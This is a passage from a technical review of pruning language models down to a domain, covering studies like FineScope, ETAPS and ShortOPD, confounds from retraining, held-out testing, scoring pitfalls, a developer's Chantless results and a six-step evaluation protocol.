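*FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a firm may have only a few examples from its domain. The method takes about ten examples and searches a large mixed collection for similar ones. It measures similarity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero. The examples it finds guide both pruning and fine-tuning.

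To test the pruning step, they removed about 30% of the parameters of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, using either the selected domain examples or books to choose which parameters to remove. They then fine-tuned both versions in the same way on domain data and measured their accuracy on MMLU questions, where guessing earns 25%.

| Subject area | Pruned on domain examples | Pruned on books | Gap |
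|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 31.1 | 28.6 | 2.5 |
| Social sciences | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 |
| Humanities | 36.6 | 31.0 | 5.5 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe this as an average gain of 11.8%, relative to the lower scores. The average gap is 3.7 percentage points. All the scores are only slightly above guessing, so even this modest gap is a large share of the remaining margin. In the humanities, that margin was almost twice as large for the model pruned on domain data as for the one pruned on general text.

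The two comparisons that found clear gaps both used books as the general text and removed whole heads and neurons. Tian and colleagues, who found a small gap, and Zhao, Pitts and Qin, who found none, used web text and removed single weights. Either difference could explain the results. Web pages include some medicine, arithmetic and code, so a mask made from them protects a little of every domain, while a mask made from novels may not. Removing whole neurons also makes it harder to keep the useful weights in a part that is mostly dispensable.

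The results for mixture-of-experts models tend to support the first explanation, since they also involve removing large parts. When Dong and colleagues removed half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, a single mask calibrated on all their domains scored only about 5 points below separate masks for each domain. A fair test for ordinary models would remove neurons and compare pruning on domain text with pruning on a broad mixture of web text. If a 50-point gap shrank to 5, most of it would have come from the choice of books as the general text.

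### How far general pruning goes

The rival to domain pruning has improved a good deal. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, present a method called ETAPS that removes 50% to 90% of a model's weights using only general web text. It makes the cuts in 32 stages. For a final pruning ratio $S_{\max}$, the share of weights removed by stage $i$ is

$$S_i = S_{\max}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{i}{32}\right)^3\right)$$

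When the target is to remove 90% of the weights, ETAPS removes about 8% in the first stage and has removed 79% by the halfway point. Between stages, it trains a small fixed number of the remaining weights on the web text. It then multiplies the gradients from this training by the size of each weight to choose which weights to remove next.

The table shows average scores on seven multiple-choice tests. For comparison, Wanda removes all the weights at once and trains nothing.

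| Weights removed | LLaMA-2-7B, Wanda | LLaMA-2-7B, ETAPS | LLaMA-2-13B, ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 70% | 35.3 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| 80% | 32.3 | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

A model completely ruined by pruning scores about 33% on these tests. The smaller model therefore kept about 60% of its margin over that floor with 70% of the weights removed, and about a fifth with 90% removed. At 70%, ETAPS scored 14 points higher than Wanda. Tian and colleagues gained 1.4 points at 75% by adding exam questions to the calibration set. The models and tests are different, but the contrast suggests that the pruning method matters more than the text used for pruning, at least for single weights.

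Much of ETAPS's performance depends on the training between pruning stages. With 90% of the weights removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21 with this training and 463 without it. The gradual schedule also matters at this level, since removing the same share of weights in one step and then training gave 34. At 50% the two schedules were about equal. None of these tests requires the model to write anything long, so they don't show whether a pruned model could still produce working code.

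A layer can lose 90% of its weights without losing any neurons. A neuron in Qwen3-14B has 15,360 weights. If pruning removes 90% of them, the neuron still has about 1,500, responds to its inputs and adds a vector to the running state. Weight pruning therefore doesn't show that a model needs only 10% to 30% of its neurons.

Tian and colleagues' results with Wanda also give a rough measure of how much easier it is to remove single weights than whole neurons. Each test removed half of the weights, but with different limits on which ones could be chosen. The average exam score was 67.3% when Wanda removed the lowest-ranked half with few restrictions on their location, 64.3% when it had to remove four of every eight neighbouring weights, and 60.0% when it had to remove two of every four. Deleting a neuron is far more restrictive, because thousands of weights have to be removed together.

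Memory use also falls by less than the share of weights removed. Randrianantenaina and colleagues note that removing 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights reduces its memory use by a factor of 4.6 rather than 10, because the positions of the remaining weights must be stored too.

### What retraining hides

Many domain-pruning studies train the model on the domain during or after pruning. Their scores, like those of Siam and colleagues' fine-tuned models, therefore mix what the remaining network could already do with what it relearned. The scores in *FineScope* can mislead in this way if compared with the wrong baseline. The table shows the percentage of short Python problems that Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models solved, where "Tuned" means fine-tuned on about 1,200 selected code examples.

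| Model | Original | Original, tuned | Pruned | Pruned, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 21 | 4 | 13 |
| MathCoder-CL-7B | 3 | 20 | 0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 55 | 26 | 49 |

After pruning and tuning, Llama scores 6 points below the original with the same tuning, though only one point below the untuned original. MathCoder, a model specialised in mathematics, solved only a little over half as many coding problems after pruning and tuning as the tuned original did, even though it seems to get better at code when pruned. Only the third column measures what the kept part could do by itself, and by that measure Llama had lost about half of its coding ability.

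Fine-tuning can affect a model's accuracy much more than the choice of mask, as D-Pruner's results show. On a medical test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the full LLaMA2-7B scored 37.6% before fine-tuning and the version pruned by D-Pruner scored 34.8%, both close to guessing. After fine-tuning on 15,000 medical examples, they scored 64.8% and 61.9%. A method that used only general text to choose its cuts reached 68.9% after the same training, although D-Pruner did better on the medical question-answering and summarising tests.

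Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *ShortOPD*. They deleted the 9 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 36 layers that change the hidden state least. To restore the model, they had it write answers to a set of prompts and trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the original model's at every position in those answers. Early on, most of the answers ended in loops, so the method cut them short and allowed longer ones as the loops became rarer.

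They repeated the training, each time leaving out one kind of prompt and using more of the others to keep the total amount of training the same.

| Prompts used in training | School mathematics | Python problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (pruned only) | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics, code and general instructions | 62.7 | 43.9 |
| No code | 58.5 | 0.6 |
| No mathematics | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| No general instructions | 54.2 | 48.2 |
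| Original model, for comparison | 88.1 | 75.0 |

Every pruned model kept the same 27 layers, so the differences between them come entirely from the training. The pruned network scored 48.2% on Python when its training included code and 0.6% when it didn't, so the higher score alone doesn't show that pruning preserved the coding parts of the network. The training method also matters. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the full-mixture model scored 21 after ordinary fine-tuning on written answers and 48 after the new method, or 55 with three passes through the data. The original model averaged 75.

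However, retraining doesn't have to teach everything from scratch. In a milder experiment that deleted only 4 layers, the pruned model solved 49.0% of the school mathematics problems in one attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts was right for 91.2% of them, which is more than the original model solved in a single attempt. The pruned model could still produce correct solutions but ranked worse ones above them, so training may only need to correct the ranking. For Python, allowing 64 attempts raised the score much less, from 2.7% to 20.1%, while the original model scored 75.0% in a single attempt. We can't tell from a retrained score how much of a skill survived pruning and how much was relearned.

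Brief training after pruning may not remove the difference between masks. Salim and colleagues trained their pruned models on about 1.5 million tokens, using a larger model as the teacher. With 10% of the heads and neurons removed, the model pruned on books scored 18.7% in mathematics before training on word problems and 15.6% afterwards, while the model pruned on word problems stayed at about 70%. The training was evidently too brief to restore the mathematical ability lost by pruning on books.

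The order of pruning and fine-tuning can matter as much as the amount of training. Zhao, Pitts and Qin removed half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights for a test of matching legal citations to the right court holdings. The model lost 61.6% of its accuracy when it was pruned before fine-tuning, 37.4% when it was pruned after fine-tuning, and 10.1% when the mask was updated during fine-tuning. On questions about medical research, the three losses were between 4.5% and 8.0%. At least for the legal test, fine-tuning evidently changes which weights matter, so a mask that works well for a fine-tuned model is a poor guide to which parts the original model used.

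One useful control is a network of the same size as the pruned model, trained from random weights on the data used to retrain the pruned model. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports this comparison for general text. A model trained on 200 billion tokens, cut to half its size by deleting layers and retrained on 50 billion more, reached a loss of 2.54. A network of that size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens reached 2.64, so keeping the trained layers lowered the loss by about 0.10. When trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, the pruned model's total, the network did better, at 2.49. A domain-pruned model's score after retraining would be evidence about the parts that pruning kept only if the model beat a network of the same size trained from scratch on the domain data used for retraining.

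## Whether a pruned model holds up on held-out tasks

A software firm will use its pruned model on programs that nobody has written yet, so a benchmark score helps the firm only if it carries over to held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in choosing what to remove. A pruned model can fail on these even if it does well on problems like those in the calibration set.

### How a mask overfits its calibration set

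Pruning often involves choosing among thousands of neurons using very little data. Lim and colleagues ranked the 17,408 neurons in a layer of Qwen3-14B using 24 contest problems. Suppose some neurons matter only for problems about percentages, which make up 5% of all problems. The chance that a set of 24 contains none is $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%, in which case those neurons would look useless and the mask would remove them. With 128 problems, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The damage would be hard to notice in an average score, because only one problem in twenty would be affected.

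A developer can also overfit by trying many masks and keeping the one with the best test score. Suppose each of 20 masks would solve 78% of Python problems in the long run. On a test of 164 problems, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If the 20 results were independent, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average. Masks for the same model fail on many of the same problems, so the real error would be smaller, but not zero.

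*Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (Yu, An and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes much of the accuracy that pruned models lose on new tasks to small calibration sets. Its method, FANG, calibrates on 128 passages of Wikipedia text. FANG sorts the tokens of these passages into seven clusters and uses the gradient score to assign each neuron to a cluster. It then prunes each group of neurons separately, so a neuron that serves a rare kind of text is compared only with others in its group. FANG puts neurons that score high for several clusters in an eighth group, which it never prunes.

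With 20% of Llama 3.1 8B removed, FANG averaged 64.5% on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 56.9% for the method it builds on. With 30% of LLaMA2-7B removed, the gain was smaller, from 57.9% to 59.8%, and two-thirds of it came from spreading the cuts differently across layers. Pruning the neuron groups separately added only 0.2 points. A variant that scored each group using only its own cluster of tokens is better evidence of overfitting. It averaged 55.9%, compared with 59.5% when every group used all the tokens equally. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tokens behind each score, but they did not test larger or smaller calibration sets.

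The researchers also calibrated LLaMA2-7B on written instructions and their answers, using the older method with the improved layer division. The pruned model averaged 60.4% on the seven tests, compared with 59.2% after calibration on Wikipedia. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.2, while FANG, calibrated on Wikipedia, had 7.2. Each mask did better on text closer to its own calibration set. The perplexity test favours FANG because the test passages come from the same collection as FANG's calibration set.

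The risk also depends on the pruning method. Wanda takes one number per input from the calibration text, the typical size of that input. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights. It looks for a sparse matrix $\widetilde W$ that changes the layer's output on the calibration inputs $X$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \lVert WX - \widetilde W X\rVert_F^2$$

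SparseGPT uses the calibration text to set millions of values in each large matrix, so the amount of text should matter more than with Wanda. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found this on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the number of calibration samples made a large difference to a chat model pruned with SparseGPT and little difference with Wanda.

### Levels of held-out test

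The table lists tests for a code model whose calibration set was short Python problems. The first four are in order of increasing strength.

| Test | Example | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same dataset | Other problems from the same collection | The mask is not tied to particular problems | Whether it depends on the collection's style and topics |
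| Another dataset in the domain | Short Python problems by other authors | The mask does not depend on one collection | Whether it copes with longer or harder work |
| Harder problems or another format | Repairing a bug in a large project | The mask kept more than easy problems need | Whether the test influenced the developer's choices |
| Tasks written after the mask was fixed | The firm's requests from the following month | Nobody could have fitted the mask to the tasks | Skills that these tasks happen not to need |
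| Off-domain tasks | Law exam questions | A low score means the mask removed something other domains need | Whether the model can still write code |

Much of the evidence for domain pruning comes from tests that use problems from the same source as the pruning data. Salim and colleagues, for example, drew their pruning and test problems from one collection of school mathematics. Liang and colleagues tested each mask on other datasets, and the domain masks did well.

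Testing a pruned model only on easy problems can miss much of the damage from pruning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned reasoning model lost 1.9 points on school word problems, 3.1 on a harder set and 14.0 on the AIME contest.

The pruned model also wrote more, averaging 799 tokens of reasoning on word problems compared with the original's 386, so it would have to generate tokens about twice as fast to finish in the same time. On AIME, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose by 13.1 points, nearly as much as accuracy fell. A higher limit might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but it would make the answers even longer.

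Tasks written after the mask is fixed also guard against contamination from the original model's training text. That text may have included a public test, and a pruned model that can recall the answers may look better than it is. The firm can run this check with little effort by fixing the mask and testing the pruned model on requests that arrive afterwards.

Off-domain tasks test the claim that domains use different parts of a model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda, calibrated on English web text, to remove half of Qwen3-8B's weights. Accuracy on short written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. Calibrating on text in the tested language recovered much of the loss, so the English mask had removed weights that matter more for other languages. A low off-domain score is weaker evidence without a second mask for comparison. ERNIE-4.5-21B,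 for instance, lost almost as much general knowledge when pruning was calibrated on general text as when it was calibrated on code.

### What loss and multiple-choice scores miss

Until 2023, most pruning studies judged their models mainly by perplexity. Jaiswal and colleagues showed that perplexity can miss declines on other tasks. They pruned Vicuna models and counted a pruned model as a match if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance. Perplexity hardly changed until 45–60% of the weights were gone, but pruned models stopped matching the original on factual questions at 30–35% at the latest, and on open-ended conversation at about 25%. The pruned models also repeated themselves more.

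The models kept some abilities under much heavier pruning. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna matched the original with about half of its weights removed. Summaries of news articles also held up well, though less so for long articles. The models apparently lost facts sooner than the ability to read. A pruned medical model might therefore do acceptable work if the firm supplies the relevant reference pages with each question.

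Long answers are more fragile than single choices because each token is another chance for a fatal mistake. Suppose pruning raises the chance of such a mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per token. A one-token multiple-choice answer is then right 99.5% of the time. A 20-token answer succeeds 90% of the time, down from 98%, and a 200-token program succeeds 37% of the time, down from 82%. Average loss over ordinary text would barely change.

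Wen and colleagues tested the effect of answer format using questions about short passages that the original model could answer both by writing the answer and by picking it from four options. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. When asked when the Azores were discovered, for example, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although it still picked 1427 from the list.

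In most of these cases, the model ranked the right answer just below its top choice. The answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5, but a model that always writes its top choice produces that token only if it ranks first. On a subset of 100 questions per language, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions where at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This agrees with the retraining experiments, in which pruned models could often still produce a correct solution but ranked others above it.

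Calibrating on all nine languages raised both kinds of score, but the gap between them stayed at about 44 points. The effect depended on model size, since Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters also lost the ability to pick the answer. All the answers in this study were only a few words long, so the results are not direct evidence about programs.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested longer answers as well as multiple choice. After Wanda removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. Part of this gap arises because guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU. The model's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which left only 43% of its original margin over guessing. Even after this adjustment, the loss was larger on school mathematics, where the score fell from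 76.8% to 19.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, pruned the same way, fell only from 86.7% to 75.8%, so one model's losses are a poor guide to another's.

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with 4-bit storage on tasks that need written answers. They pruned with SparseGPT, calibrated on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of school word problems and short Python problems solved.

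| Model and task | Original | Stored at 4 bits | Half of weights removed | Two of every four neighbouring weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 84.5 | 80.1 | 54.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 69.5 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 76.0 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Python | 79.3 | 76.8 | 68.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama 70B, mathematics | 94.7 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 61.6 |
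| Llama 70B, Python | 81.7 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 52.4 |

Storing the weights at 4 bits does much less harm than removing half of them, and it saves more memory. A mask made for mathematics or code might do better than these general ones, but it would have to do much better to match 4-bit storage.

The scoring rule can reverse a study's conclusion. Ning and colleagues scored the word problems under two rules. The strict rule accepts a number only after a fixed answer phrase, and the flexible rule looks for the number anywhere in the text. Removing half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights raised its score by 10 points under the strict rule (from 33.5% to 43.7%) and lowered it by almost 6 under the flexible rule. The strict score probably rose because the pruned model followed the answer format more often, as its mathematics had not improved.

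Limits on answer length can also distort measured results. Sadasivan (2026) trained a small model and measured a gain of 15.3 points on short Python problems with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, the gain became a loss of 8.0 points. This model was not pruned, but pruned models are at least as prone to this error, because pruning can lengthen their answers or make them repeat themselves endlessly.

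### A developer's case for very small extracts

The boldest recent figures come from a developer's own report. Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?*, published in November 2026, describes Chantless, which cuts a model down to one capability without training any weights. Chantless runs real queries through the model, records which parts contribute, and searches for a combination of high-precision, low-precision and removed parts that matches the full model's results. The table gives the four main results.

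| Capability | Source model | Held-out result | Size relative to the 16-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inkling-2-Mini | 98.67% of positive cases found, at 5% false alarms | 8.58% |
| Terminal agent | Qwen3.8-27B | 77.8% of tasks solved, full model 74.7% | 35.87% |
| Function calling | Gemma 4 E2B | 97.13% of the cases the full model got right | 20.92% |
| Detecting AI writing | Gemma 4 E2B | 99.76% of the cases the full model got right | 10.0% |

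The 8.58% does not mean that 8.58% of the neurons are enough. The classifier keeps 48 of the 128 experts in each layer, which is 37.5%. If experts made up the whole model, removing the others would leave 37.5% of the file, so the rest of the saving has to come from storing the remaining weights in fewer bits:

$$\frac{0.0858}{0.375}\times 16 \approx 3.7 \text{ bits per weight}$$

The true average must be lower still, because the attention blocks and other parts outside the experts also remain. If experts held 85% of the weights (a made-up figure), the average would be about 2.9 bits per weight. The file shrank 11.7-fold in total. Removing experts accounts for a factor of at most 2.7, and lower precision for at least 4.4.

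Comparing the classifier with the 16-bit file also makes the reduction in size look larger than a comparison with a 4-bit file would. If 4.17 gibibytes is 8.58% of the 16-bit file, the whole file would take up about 49 gibibytes, which fits the total of 26 billion weights given in Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026), an announcement of a retrained version of the same model. According to Caveman, the model already comes in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and the classifier is about a third of the size of a 4-bit file. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, reports shrinking a related Inkling model by 82% with 2-bit storage alone.

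The terminal agent may not need pruning to reach its size. Its file is 35.87% of the size of the 16-bit original, which is large enough to store every weight at 5.7 bits, and Ning and colleagues' models lost little even at 4 bits. This result is therefore weak evidence about how many neurons an agent needs.

The pruned model's 3.1-point lead over the full model is probably noise. The benchmark's previous version has 89 tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. If the newer version is about as large, the lead amounts to fewer than three tasks, and with one attempt per task each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The pruned model seems to work about as well as the original. That is still a good result, because the agent has to write long sequences of commands, and pruned models usually fail at this.

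The two Gemma results count only cases that the full model got right. For function calling there were 418 of these, and the extract got about 406 of them right. This fairly measures how closely the extract copies the original, but not its overall accuracy. If the original got 80% of all calls right, the extract would get at least about 78% right, plus any calls it got right where the original failed. For AI writing, Deus Experiments acknowledges that one of the two datasets, on its own, misses the two-point margin it had set, which isn't visible in the combined 99.76%.

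The classifier's last refinement, setting 424 rows of weights in the final layers to zero, raised the share of positive cases found only from 98.33% to 98.67%. If the test set had 300 positive cases, the smallest number consistent with both percentages, that gain would be a single case.

The results table has no off-domain scores and no comparison with masks made from general text, so it can't show whether the removed experts were specialized for other domains or were redundant. The code and masks are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

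### Small trained models as the alternative

Deus Experiments argues that a firm may not find a small model that fits both its budget and its needs. Where one exists, though, it is the obvious baseline for a pruned model. Jaiswal and colleagues removed 46% of the weights from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which left it with as many as the 7-billion version. The 7-billion version scored 46.7% on MMLU. The pruned model scored 46.3% with SparseGPT, 45.3% with Wanda and 31.7% when they deleted the smallest weights, so pruning the larger model brought no benefit on this test.

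von Rad and colleagues' comparison includes a half-size model called Minitron. Its developers cut down Llama 3.1 8B by narrowing its layers and then trained the result to imitate the original.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 28.3 |
| Half of weights removed, Wanda | 40.6 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Half of weights removed, SparseGPT | 48.3 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
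| Minitron, half the size | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.7 |
| All weights, stored at 4 bits | 61.2 | 73.3 | 28.3 |

The trained model was clearly better at knowledge and mathematics but worse at following instructions. It is also half the size, unlike a model with scattered zeros. The 4-bit version beat every other compressed version on every test, at about a quarter of the original size. None of the pruned versions was fitted to one domain, though von Rad and colleagues report that calibrating on reasoning tasks can raise a pruned model's reasoning scores by up to 50% relative to its earlier score.

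### A classifier, a benchmark and a profession

People use "narrow" for work that varies widely in scope. A classifier makes one judgement per input, so only information relevant to that judgement matters. Dalvi and colleagues needed only 10 values from BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. A benchmark is broader, but its problems share a format and usually cover few topics. A profession has no fixed list of tasks. A programmer reads customers' complaints, writes database queries, explains designs to colleagues and sometimes has to understand tax rules because the software calculates tax.

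The two Gemma extracts suggest that broader tasks need larger extracts. Both come from the same model, but the one that writes function calls takes up 1.95 gigabytes, about twice as much as the one that only judges whether a text is AI-written. The ratio is rough because Deus Experiments may not have made either as small as possible. Still, evidence that a classifier fits into a tenth of a model's file doesn't support the claim that a domain as broad as medicine does.

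The same caution applies to research on how sparse models are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Cammarata's essay and to Tigges and colleagues' result that the strongest 7.8% of expert activations are nearly enough. testingthewaters argues that such findings are only as general as the prompts and documents used to produce them, and asks what those were. The author suggests trying texts that a model can't handle by habit, such as observations from a randomly generated process whose pattern the model has to work out from the prompt alone. The other examples are nonsense text, strings known to make models behave oddly, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

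The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to doubt the sparsity figures. But its list is useful for testing a pruned model, because inputs in real work are often messy. A coding assistant receives error logs thousands of lines long, half-finished functions, and instructions for in-house tools that did not exist when the model was trained. A pruning mask calibrated on clean exercises may have removed neurons needed to handle such inputs.

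### A short protocol

1. **State the claim before pruning.** "This mask is enough for Python functions of up to 50 lines" is testable. "This mask is enough for code" is not, unless the tests cover most of what programmers do.

2. **Split the data.** Use one set to calibrate and a second to choose the method, the pruning ratio and any thresholds. Keep a third closed until the mask is final, and include in it a different dataset, harder problems, untidy inputs and tasks written after the mask was fixed. Add a set of off-domain tasks.

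3. **Run the controls at the same pruning ratio.** These are random pruning, reverse pruning and a calibration swap, with a broad mixture of web text as the general text. Then compare the result with two models of the same file size: the full model at lower precision, and a small model trained on the same domain data.

4. **Repeat the runs.** Draw several calibration sets and several random masks, and report the spread. Compare models problem by problem. If a pruned model fails 10 of 164 problems that the original solved, and solves 4 that the original failed, the gap is 3.7 points. Two equally good models that disagree on 14 problems would split them at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

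5. **Let the model write full answers.** Set a generous length limit and report it, along with the scoring rule, the average answer length and the share of answers that loop or reach the limit. For multiple-choice tests, give the margin over guessing.

6. **Report size and accuracy separately.** Give the share of neurons, weights or experts removed, the average number of bits per weight, the file size, the peak memory and the time to a finished answer. Give accuracy on all test items, including those that the original model got wrong, and show the scores before any retraining next to the scores after it.
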